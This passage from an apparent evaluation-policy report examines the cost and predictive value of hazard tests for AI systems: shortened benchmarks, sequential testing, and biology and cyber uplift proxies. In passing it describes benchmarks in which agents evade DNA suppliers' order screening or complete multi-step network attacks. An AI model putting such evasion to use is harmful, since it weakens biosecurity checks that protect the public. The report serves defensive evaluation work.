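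Separating practice from scoring can limit the cost. Artificial Analysis does this in a robot simulation it introduced in November 2026. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then scored on ten new scenes. The practice raises the number of attempts by half. At the same ratio, monthly agentic tests would cost about $51 million instead of $34 million. For a hazard test, the tester would also have to decide what counts as fair practice, since an attacker could practise for much longer.

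### Cheaper tokens and larger budgets

Token prices are falling, but the amount of text a good test needs is growing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on benchmarks of scientific reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were bigger and did more reasoning before answering.

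If the provider keeps its base model at today's level of ability and moves customers to cheaper models as they appear, the $34 million bill could fall to between $3.4 million and $6.8 million in a year. If it always moves them to the newest model, the bill could rise to between $102 million and $611 million.

The cheaper case is probably optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found the fall of 5 to 10 times by looking only at models that offered the best score for their price. Across all models, prices fell only about half as fast, and a provider may choose its base model for speed or some other quality. The trend is also hard to see in more recent data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the quality-adjusted price of a completed task from April 2025. Its main estimate is a rise of 0.31 a year, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The interval is this wide mainly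 because the paper uses token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month.

Newer models can use fewer tokens and still cost more to run. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the company's general index but cost about 20% more to run. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses a third of the tokens in coding tasks, and the cost per task rose by 15%.

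A hazard tester may not get that saving. An efficient model finishes sooner when it succeeds, but a failed attempt can continue until it reaches the token limit. In a hazard test, most attempts may fail. With the mix of cached, fresh and output tokens assumed earlier for the cyber range, a failed attempt of 100 million tokens would cost about $74 with GPT-5.6 Sol at its September price and $185 with Astra, the full 2.5 times as much.

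The token limits keep rising. AISI calls the 2.5 million tokens it allowed on narrow cyber tasks relatively low. Its cyber ranges allow up to 40 times as many, so the price per token would have to fall by a factor of 40 for an attempt to cost the same. AISI's *Optimal stopping* puts some frontier evaluations at hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest budget a model can make good use of has grown over time.

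Cheaper tokens help attackers too, as AISI points out. If the price per token halves, a tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with $1,000 has to allow twice as many tokens, and still spends $1,000 per attempt. Testing 1,000 states monthly with one such attempt each would cost $12 million a year at any token price. Falling prices save the provider money only on tests where extra tokens stop improving the results, so a hazard test that behaved like HealthBench would get cheaper, while one that behaved like AISI's cyber tasks might not.

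## How far can automated tests be shortened?

Running fewer tasks cuts the bill whatever happens to token prices. The simplest way is to draw a random sample of a test's questions and treat the system's score on them as an estimate of its full score. The typical error of that estimate is:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

The standard error of a score from a random sample of questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions that the system gets right and n is the size of the sample. For a system that gets half of them right, 100 questions give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400. Researchers can now shorten some question sets more than a hundredfold by using more efficient methods. Agentic tests are much harder to shorten. Much of this research was also about ranking models, whereas a hazard tester needs to know whether one system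 has crossed a threshold.

### Questions that stand in for others

Most methods start from a table of past results, with a row for each earlier model and a column for each question. If the models that get question 12 right nearly always get question 80 right too, asking both adds little information. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) found many such pairs in six language benchmarks, where confidence in the correct answers to both questions rose and fell together across models.

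One method groups questions if earlier models behaved alike on them, then keeps the most central question from each group. A new model answers only those questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. Suppose 300 questions fall into groups of 150, 90 and 60. A model that correctly answers the central questions from the first and third groups has an estimated score of (150 + 60) ÷ 300, or 70%. A tester would want more than three groups, but not always many more. According to Hugging Face, 1 to 30 questions were enough to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

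Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, replaces the groups with a formula:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αθ − β))**

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is β, and α sets how sharply the chance of answering correctly rises with ability. For a question with α = 1 and β = 2, models of ability 1, 2 and 3 have a 27%, 50% and 73% chance, respectively.

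*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) applied this to language models. The method first estimates α and β for every question from earlier models' answers. A new model then answers a small set of questions, and the software finds the ability that makes those answers most likely. The formula uses that ability to give the model's chance of answering each remaining question correctly, and these chances replace the missing answers in its score. A second version averages the result with a weighted score like the one in *Anchor Points*, and usually does better. Hugging Face reports that the method cut MMLU, a broad academic exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

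Work since 2025 suggests that the choice of questions matters less than how the full score is estimated from the answers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per new model. The plain average of a random sample missed the full score by 4.8 points. Applying a regression to random samples, using a formula learned from earlier models to predict the full score from the sampled answers, cut the error to 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the better version of *tinyBenchmarks*.

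Choosing questions carefully can still improve a shortened test. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, pick questions that each predict the full score well but overlap little with one another, and then fit a regression. With full results from 30 earlier models, this beat the other methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. It did worse when few earlier models were available, which may be usual for a hazard test whose developer keeps the results private. *Learning More from Less* (2026) addresses that shortage by using only the earlier models' average score on each question, which is more stable than separate scores from a handful of models.

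*Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) finds that random samples often work well but are unstable, a drawback that averages don't show. A tester who draws only one sample may therefore get a poor one, and a provider that uses the same poor sample to test all its states would repeat the same error on every one.

### Testing in rounds and stopping early

A tester can also spend different amounts on different systems. Flash-HELM, a procedure that Perlitz and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, gives every model a small test and spends more only on the models that come out near the top. They found that 100 to 200 times less computing produced nearly the same ranking on HELM, the Stanford suite. That would cut HELM's highest price per model from $10,926 to between $55 and $109.

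A provider with 1,000 adapted states could test each one on 30 questions, then test the 100 highest scorers on another 270. This would take 57,000 answers instead of the 300,000 needed to test every state on all 300 questions. But the standard error in the first round can be as high as 9 percentage points, so a dangerous state could score too low by chance to reach the second round.

In adaptive testing, software re-estimates the model's ability after every answer, then picks a question that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right. If all questions are equally good at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, the information in one answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so 100 questions at the 50% level measure ability as precisely as 526 at the 95% level. Adaptive testing helps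 most when the systems differ widely in ability. Copies of one base model mostly start with similar abilities, so a fixed set of questions that suits the base model should do almost as well as an adaptive test.

Software can also determine when to stop a test. *BayesAME* (2026) can set the number of questions automatically, so the tester need not fix it in advance. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. Suppose the base model solves 20% of a suite's tasks, and the provider would worry about a state that solved 40%. The tester gives the tasks in random order and keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at a 40% success rate to how likely they are at 20%. Each success doubles the ratio (0.4 ÷ 0.2) and each failure multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8). The test ends when the ratio goes above 19 or below 1/19.

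These limits give about a 5% chance of flagging a state that is still at 20% and a 5% chance of clearing one at 40%. The test would end early if the first five tasks all succeeded or the first 11 all failed. The average length is about 30 tasks for a state at 20% and 25 for one at 40%, while a fixed-length test needs about 54 tasks for the same error rates. A tester can't get this saving by running an ordinary significance test after every task and stopping at the first significant result, because that would produce far more false alarms.

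Early stopping saves money but takes longer. If each task takes eight hours, 30 tasks in sequence take ten days, while 54 tasks side by side take eight hours. Running ten at a time and checking the ratio after each batch would usually take about a day and keep much of the saving.

If one success is enough to show that a system has a capability, testers can stop there. At Claude Mythos Preview's success rate of three in ten on AISI's cyber range, they would make an average of 3.2 attempts instead of ten, and the estimated bill would fall from $4,625 to about $1,500. Testing a system that never succeeds would still cost the full amount, though, and most adapted states may never succeed.

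### Why agentic tests shrink less

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) shortens benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. The choice draws on item response theory, since tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to separate one agent from another. On seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a run by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5. The filter kept 82 of GAIA's 165 tasks, so the $34 million bill for testing 1,000 states monthly would fall to about $17 million.

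Agentic benchmarks are already short. Those in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307 tasks, so there is less to remove than in a set of 14,000 questions. Their tasks also overlap less. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. At 0.03, success on one task barely predicts success on another, so no single task can represent a group. Each remaining task also still requires a long run, and its result depends partly on chance.

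The short version also preserved rankings much better than scores. Even when Ndzomga tested it on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method for each benchmark ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The R² of the predicted scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On Online Mind2Web it fell below zero. An adapted state with new skills and tools has, in effect, a new scaffold, so the results for unfamiliar scaffolds are more relevant to retesting.

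A tester who needs scores should choose tasks differently. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) studied retesting agents after a change to the model, prompt or tools in *Evaluating More with Less*. One of their methods, which needs no past results, sorts tasks into categories, for example by software project and length, and takes one from each category in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, testing GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 tasks chosen this way cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the score differed by 0.8 points from the score on all 500.

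That example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With a fifth of the tasks, its median error ranged from 1.7 points on Online Mind2Web to 13.8 points on a set of programming contests, where a random sample was off by only 4.2 points. A fivefold saving therefore seems possible for some agentic tests, but testers would need to check the error on each test first.

Tests that involve training models can hardly be shortened without losing information. Testing a new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, and leaving out a dataset means not learning how the design handles that kind of problem. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that skips running the agent's code. This cuts the cost from $9,500 to about $4,200, but the test no longer checks whether the reproduced experiments work.

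### Comparing a state with its own base model

A provider often wants to know how far a state has moved from its base model, which is an easier question than how capable the state is in absolute terms. As with experts who rate both states, it helps to give both systems the same questions, so that the difficulty of each question largely cancels out. For two systems that score around 50%, a test with 80% power needs roughly:

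**questions ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × (1 − r) ÷ (difference)²**

If the two systems answer separate random sets of questions, their results are uncorrelated, and detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,570 questions per system. If both answer the same questions and the correlation between their results is 0.8, about 310 are enough.

The saving comes from the questions that both systems get right or both get wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, their results differ on about 10% of questions. Out of 310, the adapted state might gain 23 that the base model got wrong and lose 8 that it got right, and only those 31 affect the measured difference. A 5-point gain requires the systems to differ on at least 5% of questions, which limits the correlation to about 0.9 and means the test needs at least about 160 questions.

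The base model only has to answer the questions once. At the earlier price of $20 for 300 questions, 12,000 tests a year would cost about $250,000 if each had 310 questions and $1.26 million if each had 1,570.

The assumed correlation of 0.8 may be too high for agents. If many attempts succeed or fail by chance, even the same system's results will vary from one run to the next. A tester can measure this by running the base model twice. If the two runs correlate at only 0.6, the base model and an adapted state probably won't correlate more strongly, and the test will need about 630 questions. Making several attempts at each question raises the correlation but also multiplies the cost.

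Most agentic suites are too small for such comparisons even at full length. With one attempt at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite and a correlation of 0.8, a tester could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. Shortening the suite to 24 tasks would raise this minimum to about 18 points.

### A ranking is not a threshold

Several of these methods save a lot because a ranking can stay correct even when the scores are biased. If a short test adds 20 points to every model's score, the order stays the same, but a state of a system could appear to cross a threshold that it is nowhere near. Asgari and colleagues found errors of this size when they chose tasks of middling difficulty from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. Scores on the short version differed from full scores by a median of 20.4 points, compared with 3.0 for a random sample. The typical agent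 fails 73% of the full set, so a set of tasks that half of agents solve makes it look better. Ndzomga warns against using the filter for claims about absolute capability.

A regression can correct such a bias, but only for models like those that supplied the past results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this by learning from the weaker half of models and predicting the scores of the top 30%. The regression's error on random questions rose from 2.9 points to 13.6. The error of a plain average over random questions stayed at 4.6, and only one method beat it, at 4.0. That method starts from the plain average and uses past results only to adjust for whether the sampled questions were easier or harder than the rest.

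They also claim that random sampling beats every method if it uses twice as many questions. Their averages support this for the stronger models, but not for models like the earlier ones, where random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and the best method had an error of 2.7 with only 50.

Bowyer and colleagues found that their predictions tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. In a hazard test, underestimation is most dangerous for the strongest systems. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their short tests on models much better or worse than the earlier ones.

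Many adapted states should be safe from this problem, because a lightly trained copy answers most questions as its base model did. Bowyer and colleagues give checkpoints from a single training run as an example of where short tests would be useful. But a short test can miss a narrow new skill. Suppose 15 of 300 questions depend on a particular laboratory technique, and a state learns to answer all of them. A random selection of 30 questions has about a 20% chance of including none of the 15, in which case the state's score would not change.

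Selecting questions by past results can make this worse, since it doesn't drop them at random. Ndzomga's filter removes the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, on the grounds that they add mostly noise to a ranking. A new dangerous ability might well appear first on one of those tasks. Grouping questions has a similar weakness. If earlier models failed 40 virology questions together, one question may represent all 40, and a system state that can answer 39 of them would score zero if the one it failed was the representative.

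There is little direct evidence on adapted systems. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that grouping can be unreliable for a model specialised to one domain. When Bowyer and colleagues predicted scores for model families left out of the past results, their method lost some of its lead but generally stayed ahead. Studies by Ndzomga and by Asgari and colleagues compared agents with different models, scaffolds and tools, which is closer to the case of a changing product. None of these studies followed a single agent as it built up memories or saved skills, so it is not yet known how much a short test would miss on such a system.

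Testers can reduce the risk by drawing questions from every category of dangerous skill, as Asgari and colleagues do with software tasks. They can also rotate the questions. Giving a state a different tenth of a 300-question set each month would cover the whole set in ten months, but a dangerous skill could go unnoticed for much of that time. Finally, they can give a few adapted states the full test each month and add the results to the table of past models, which would make later predictions more relevant to that product.

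Checking individual answers as well as the total also helps. If the base model failed a question 20 times out of 20 and an adapted state gets it right, the tester should ask it again several times, along with related questions that the short version left out. One success could be luck, since 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, but repeating one question a few times costs far less than running a full test.

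Cheap question sets can be shortened the most, but doing so saves little money, so it is often better to run them in full. Testing one state costs $240, including the server and the stand-ins for the customer's tools, and cutting 300 questions to 30 would save only $18 of that.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

Instead of dropping tasks, a tester could run all of them with few tokens and forecast the score at a larger budget. The simplest forecast extends a straight line. If a system's score rises by 10 points between 500,000 and 5 million tokens per task, it might rise by another 10 by 50 million. That forecast would be far too high on HealthBench, where scores level off early, but it could be too low for a new model that gains more from extra tokens than last year's did.

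AISI says it is an open question whether runs with small token budgets can predict performance with large ones, and that it is developing forecasting methods. One obstacle is that agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so smaller runs provide no successes on those tasks to base a forecast on. Forecasters may need to measure partial progress, such as how many of a cyber range's 32 steps an agent completes.

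They also can't assume that a new version will succeed wherever its predecessor did. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A related approach predicts the score on one benchmark from scores on others, so that a provider could run the cheap benchmarks and estimate its scores on the expensive ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tries this on 133 benchmarks and also estimates how reliable each prediction is. The possible sources of error it considers include a shortage of published scores and the lack of a closely related benchmark. Both could well affect hazard tests, whose results are often private.

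Predicting the results of repeated attempts has worked better, at least for programming. Bowyer and colleagues chose questions using models' results on single attempts, then predicted the share of a benchmark that a model would solve within up to 64 attempts. Regression on questions chosen by the Anchor Points method worked best when they kept 10% or 15% of the benchmark. The new model has fewer questions to answer, but it still has to make all its attempts at each one.

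A short test designed for one number of attempts may not suit another. If attempts are independent, a question that a model gets right half the time on one attempt is almost certain to be solved within eight, so it no longer separates models. A question with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of being solved within 64 attempts, but a tester who picked only questions of medium difficulty on a single attempt would have dropped it.

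A provider could fit its own forecast by running a few adapted states at both a low and a high token budget, then running the rest only at the low one. This would work as long as all the states use extra tokens in much the same way. Memory could break that assumption, because rereading it uses up part of the budget.

AISI is also trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model reach harder tasks. A tester who knew that point could stop there without losing much. But finding the point requires running the model past it at least once, and any adaptation that makes the system better at long tasks could change where it lies.

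## How well do cheap tests predict full assessments?

Using a screening proxy to predict the result of a different, more demanding test is harder than using a shortened benchmark to estimate the full benchmark's score. In biology, the best-documented attempt predicted poorly. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, but in a laboratory trial, novices who could use o3 and competing models finished the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

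### What the laboratory trial found

Hong and colleagues counted four successes among the 77 people with AI and five among the 76 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results point to modest help. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and they had a higher completion rate than people without it on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results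 would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four.

Most specialists had expected much more. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, and the table gives their median answers. The ratios are rough because each is one median divided by the other.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong track records | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
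| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but their predicted ratio was the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.42. They seem to have misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI, although there were only 17 virologists. The trial clearly contradicts the overall prediction that 27% of people with AI would finish, since that would have been about 21 people and only four finished. It does not rule out the overall predicted ratio of 2.25.

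### What the computer-only study found

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect that had not appeared in the laboratory. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another set of difficult biology questions, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts scored 31.0%.

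The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. A model's own score therefore did not reliably predict what a person could achieve with it, even when both answered the same kind of question.

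AI made no clear difference on a long virology design problem, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so people without AI already had the most useful thing a model could have found. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves little weight.

The computer-only study is closer to a benchmark than the laboratory trial is, because a novice who copies a model's answer to a written question gets the marks for it. Many participants did defer to the models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift study also test the model alone, partly to identify results where the person only passed on the model's answer.

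### Why the results differ

One possible reason is tacit skill, the know-how that people learn by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But specialists expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit skill, and both groups did better at it than expected. AI also seemed to help most with cell culture.

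People struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Better elicitation might have prevented some of these errors. In *ABC-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% at designing DNA fragments when it could run code and check its own work. The participants could use models from the same series. The two tasks are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the model could do more than the novices got out of it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells may give a model more information than a beginner's description.

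Other evidence counts against weak elicitation as the main cause. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and people who used them more were not reliably better at cell culture. However, the amount of use is a crude measure of skill with the models.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Based on the pooled estimate, an effect larger than 2.62-fold on a typical laboratory task is unlikely, whereas accuracy in the computer-only study more than tripled.

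If tacit skill is the obstacle, scores on virology questions will keep overstating the danger until models get better at showing people what to do. If the obstacle is that novices are bad at using the models, the gap between scores and actual danger could close as they learn, without any change in the models or their scores.

### Six candidate proxies

#### General capability scores

The cheapest proxy is a general capability score that someone has already measured. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, so a general index may provide much of the same information as a virology exam. Some of that correlation is misleading, because any two abilities that improve every year will correlate across models released over several years, even if neither depends on the other. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a fairer check. A general score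 will also barely change when a system adapts by learning one narrow skill.

#### Knowledge questions

The WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which measures what open models can do with their safeguards removed, uses the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model doesn't have to write out a response, so a run costs little more than processing the questions, or about $4 if we assume 200 tokens per question and $5 per million tokens.

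A high score on WMDP is hard to interpret. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that much of the test covers harmless specialist knowledge, such as the advantages of one method of comparing DNA sequences over another. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), several models already match or exceed experts on WMDP's biology questions.

#### Troubleshooting questions

The 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test are closer to what someone in a laboratory would ask. o3 scored 43.8% and experts scored 22.1%, so developers could no longer argue that the model knew less than an expert, though it still had plenty of room to improve. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone averaged 41.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about ten points above the experts.

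#### Agentic biology tasks

*ABC-Bench* tests whether agents can design DNA fragments, get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and program a laboratory robot. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on these tasks, while the best models had perfect scores on the fragment and robot tasks. Some of the experts lost marks for coding errors, so their scores may understate their skill in biology. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task.

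Unlike the question sets, this benchmark has been compared with physical work. In three experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code for a real robot, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly every time. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task. A person passed the robot's error messages back to the model, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. The simulation therefore underestimated the model, although three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

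#### Short cyber challenges

According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test skills in isolation, but it finished the 32-step network attack in only three of ten attempts.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula that helps to explain the difference. If an attack needs every one of k steps to succeed, then:

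**chance of finishing = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

Each p is the chance of passing one step after passing all the earlier ones. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time finishes 19% of its attacks. At 98% per step, it finishes 52%. A tester who measured only single steps would see the score rise by three percentage points near the top of the scale and might call the test saturated, even though the chance of a complete attack had almost tripled.

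Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. In a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) interprets AISI's results as roughly on trend for the short challenges and sees the more significant change in the long attack.

Success can also drop sharply from one stage to the next. In a competition described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the results correspond to about 13 of 46 attacks gaining a first foothold, six reaching a user's files and one gaining full control. The 15-minute time limit probably exaggerated the drop.

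Cyber ranges differ too much in difficulty for one to represent them all. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed half of a different set of ranges. A comparison of short challenges and ranges also has to fix the token budget for both.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two ranges, but seven are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If their scores on short challenges and on a range had a correlation of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.96.

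#### Short research tasks

Testers who worry about AI speeding up its own development would like to predict month-long projects from tasks that take hours. One way is to assume that a system fails at a constant rate per hour of human work:

**chance of finishing = 0.8^(task length ÷ 80% time horizon)**

With the 14-hour horizon that AISI estimated for the most capable models on its cyber tasks, this gives predicted success rates of 98% for a one-hour task, 73% for a 20-hour task and 8% for a 160-hour task, which is about a month of work. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on a 20-hour cyber range, which suggests that 73% is too optimistic. However, ten attempts are few, and a range differs from a short challenge in more than length.

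Extrapolating from short tasks to long projects is probably harder for research than for other work. A short research task usually comes with a goal and a scoring rule, while a long project requires choosing the question and noticing when a promising result is wrong.

None of the six proxies seems to have a published correlation with a fuller hazard test. The table gives the nearest evidence for each, with any prices from earlier sections.

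| Proxy | Cost of one run | Evidence from a fuller test | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | $12–$975 for 300 tasks | None for uplift | Not while its makers keep adding harder tasks |
| Knowledge questions (WMDP) | About $4 | None | Largely, in biology |
| Troubleshooting questions | $20–$960 | Large gain on a computer, no clear gain in a laboratory | Yes, for ruling out risk |
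| Agentic biology (*ABC-Bench*) | Not published | Three successful robot runs | On two of three tasks |
| Short cyber challenges | About $3,550 | 73% on expert tasks, three in ten on a range | Nearly, with large token budgets |
| Short research tasks (RE-Bench) | $140–$840 plus model fees | None | Unclear |

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose combining several proxies. They define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and suggest predicting it by regression:

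**predicted uplift = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ**

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when one benchmark score rises by a point. A developer would estimate them from past trials. For a minor new version, it would then run only the benchmarks, saving human trials for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift passes a threshold. The benchmarks could differ by hazard, for example biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tasks for cyberattacks.

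A provider with 1,000 adapted states needs some way to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but there is too little data to fit a model. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, five of which report a total of nine uplift ratios. These ratios come from different tasks, such as planning an attack and answering research questions, and from different scoring methods. At most four seem to come from the same kind of task. A regression on four benchmarks would fit four results perfectly even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

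The ratios also vary for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's planning studies, 1.5 in another and 1.32 in a study of virus reconstruction. Its benchmark scores are the same in all three cases, so they can't explain the difference. The two biology studies described above add little evidence, because neither gives a separate uplift for each model.

Trials also tend to test older models than the ones a regression would need to cover. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. A regression fitted to old trials would have to extrapolate to scores higher than any in its data.

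Vaccaro and colleagues also discuss how well a safe task must stand in for a dangerous one that nobody can ethically test. In an appendix, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25 between the uplift on the two tasks. The share of variation that a correlation r explains is:

**variance explained = r²**

A proxy test that has a correlation of 0.25 with the full assessment accounts for about 6% of the variance in the assessment's results. Using such a proxy would reduce the typical forecasting error by only 3%. If both measures follow a normal distribution and a tester selects the tenth of system states with the highest proxy scores, the selection will include about 19% of the most dangerous tenth, compared with 10% for a random selection.

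The main text suggests a stricter standard, an R² above 0.25 on new data, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.5. A test at that threshold would catch about 32% of the most dangerous tenth.

Even showing that a weak correlation exists takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero:

**pairs of results needed ≈ 3 + (2.8 ÷ arctanh r)²**

This gives 123 pairs for a correlation of 0.25 and 29 for a correlation of 0.5. At METR's proposed pace of two laboratory trials a year, collecting results for 123 different models would take more than 60 years.

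A noisy trial can also make a good proxy look bad. If chance accounts for half of the variance in trial results, even a perfect proxy will correlate with them at only about 0.71.

### Ruling a hazard out and establishing one

A proxy can still be useful if it measures something that the harm requires. The chain of steps in a cyberattack implies a simple limit:

**chance of the whole ≤ chance of its least likely necessary step**

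If people with AI manage one necessary step only 2% of the time, they can't complete the whole process more than 2% of the time, so a low score can rule a hazard out. A 98% success rate on that step doesn't establish the hazard, because people could still fail at other steps. According to METR, developers used biology benchmarks to rule out hazards in this way until models began to beat the experts.

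The argument holds only if the person needs the model's help with that step. A model that is bad at troubleshooting virology may be little help to a novice, but a trained virologist may not need that help and could use the model for something else. A person might also avoid a difficult step by buying a finished product or paying someone else to do the work.

A test can no longer be used this way once models saturate it, and writing harder questions may not fix this. If an attack requires only the skill of an ordinary laboratory technician, a model's failure on problems that leading scientists can't solve does not make the attack less likely to succeed. The new questions have to test another skill that the attack needs and the model lacks, and eventually nobody may be able to find one.

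Once a model no longer scores low, its developer needs evidence about the whole process. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues call AISI's 32-step range the best available public proxy for multi-step autonomous attacks, but warn that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed. They built an illustrative model of expected harm for cyber risk, but found the evidence in biology too thin to set even a minimum threshold.

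### From different models to states of one model

A provider retesting its own product faces a different problem, because evidence across models may not apply to many versions of the same one. The spread of ability among adapted states is usually much narrower. If a proxy has a correlation of r with a fuller test across models, and its scores vary u times as much among adapted states as among models, then:

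**correlation among states ≈ r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)**

If a proxy's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with full assessment results across models, and the spread among states is a tenth of the spread across models, the correlation among states is only about 0.2. The proxy could reliably tell a weak model from a strong one and still be nearly useless for deciding which of 1,000 customers' copies to examine.

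That calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that prediction errors are as large among states as among models. Some of those errors come from differences in how companies train their models, and all copies of one base model share that history. If the errors also shrink to a tenth, the correlation stays at 0.9.

Published retests do not settle how well cheap tests predict full assessments. The Safety Gap Toolkit can measure a modified model's knowledge separately from its willingness to help, but it does not compare WMDP scores with a fuller test. For its study of harmful fine-tuning, Token Buncher rewrote WMDP questions to include a malicious purpose. This makes the questions more realistic, but a higher score could mean the model has become more willing, more knowledgeable or both. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black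 retested a biological model after further training and found a clear improvement on the training data but a smaller, statistically insignificant one on similar unseen data.

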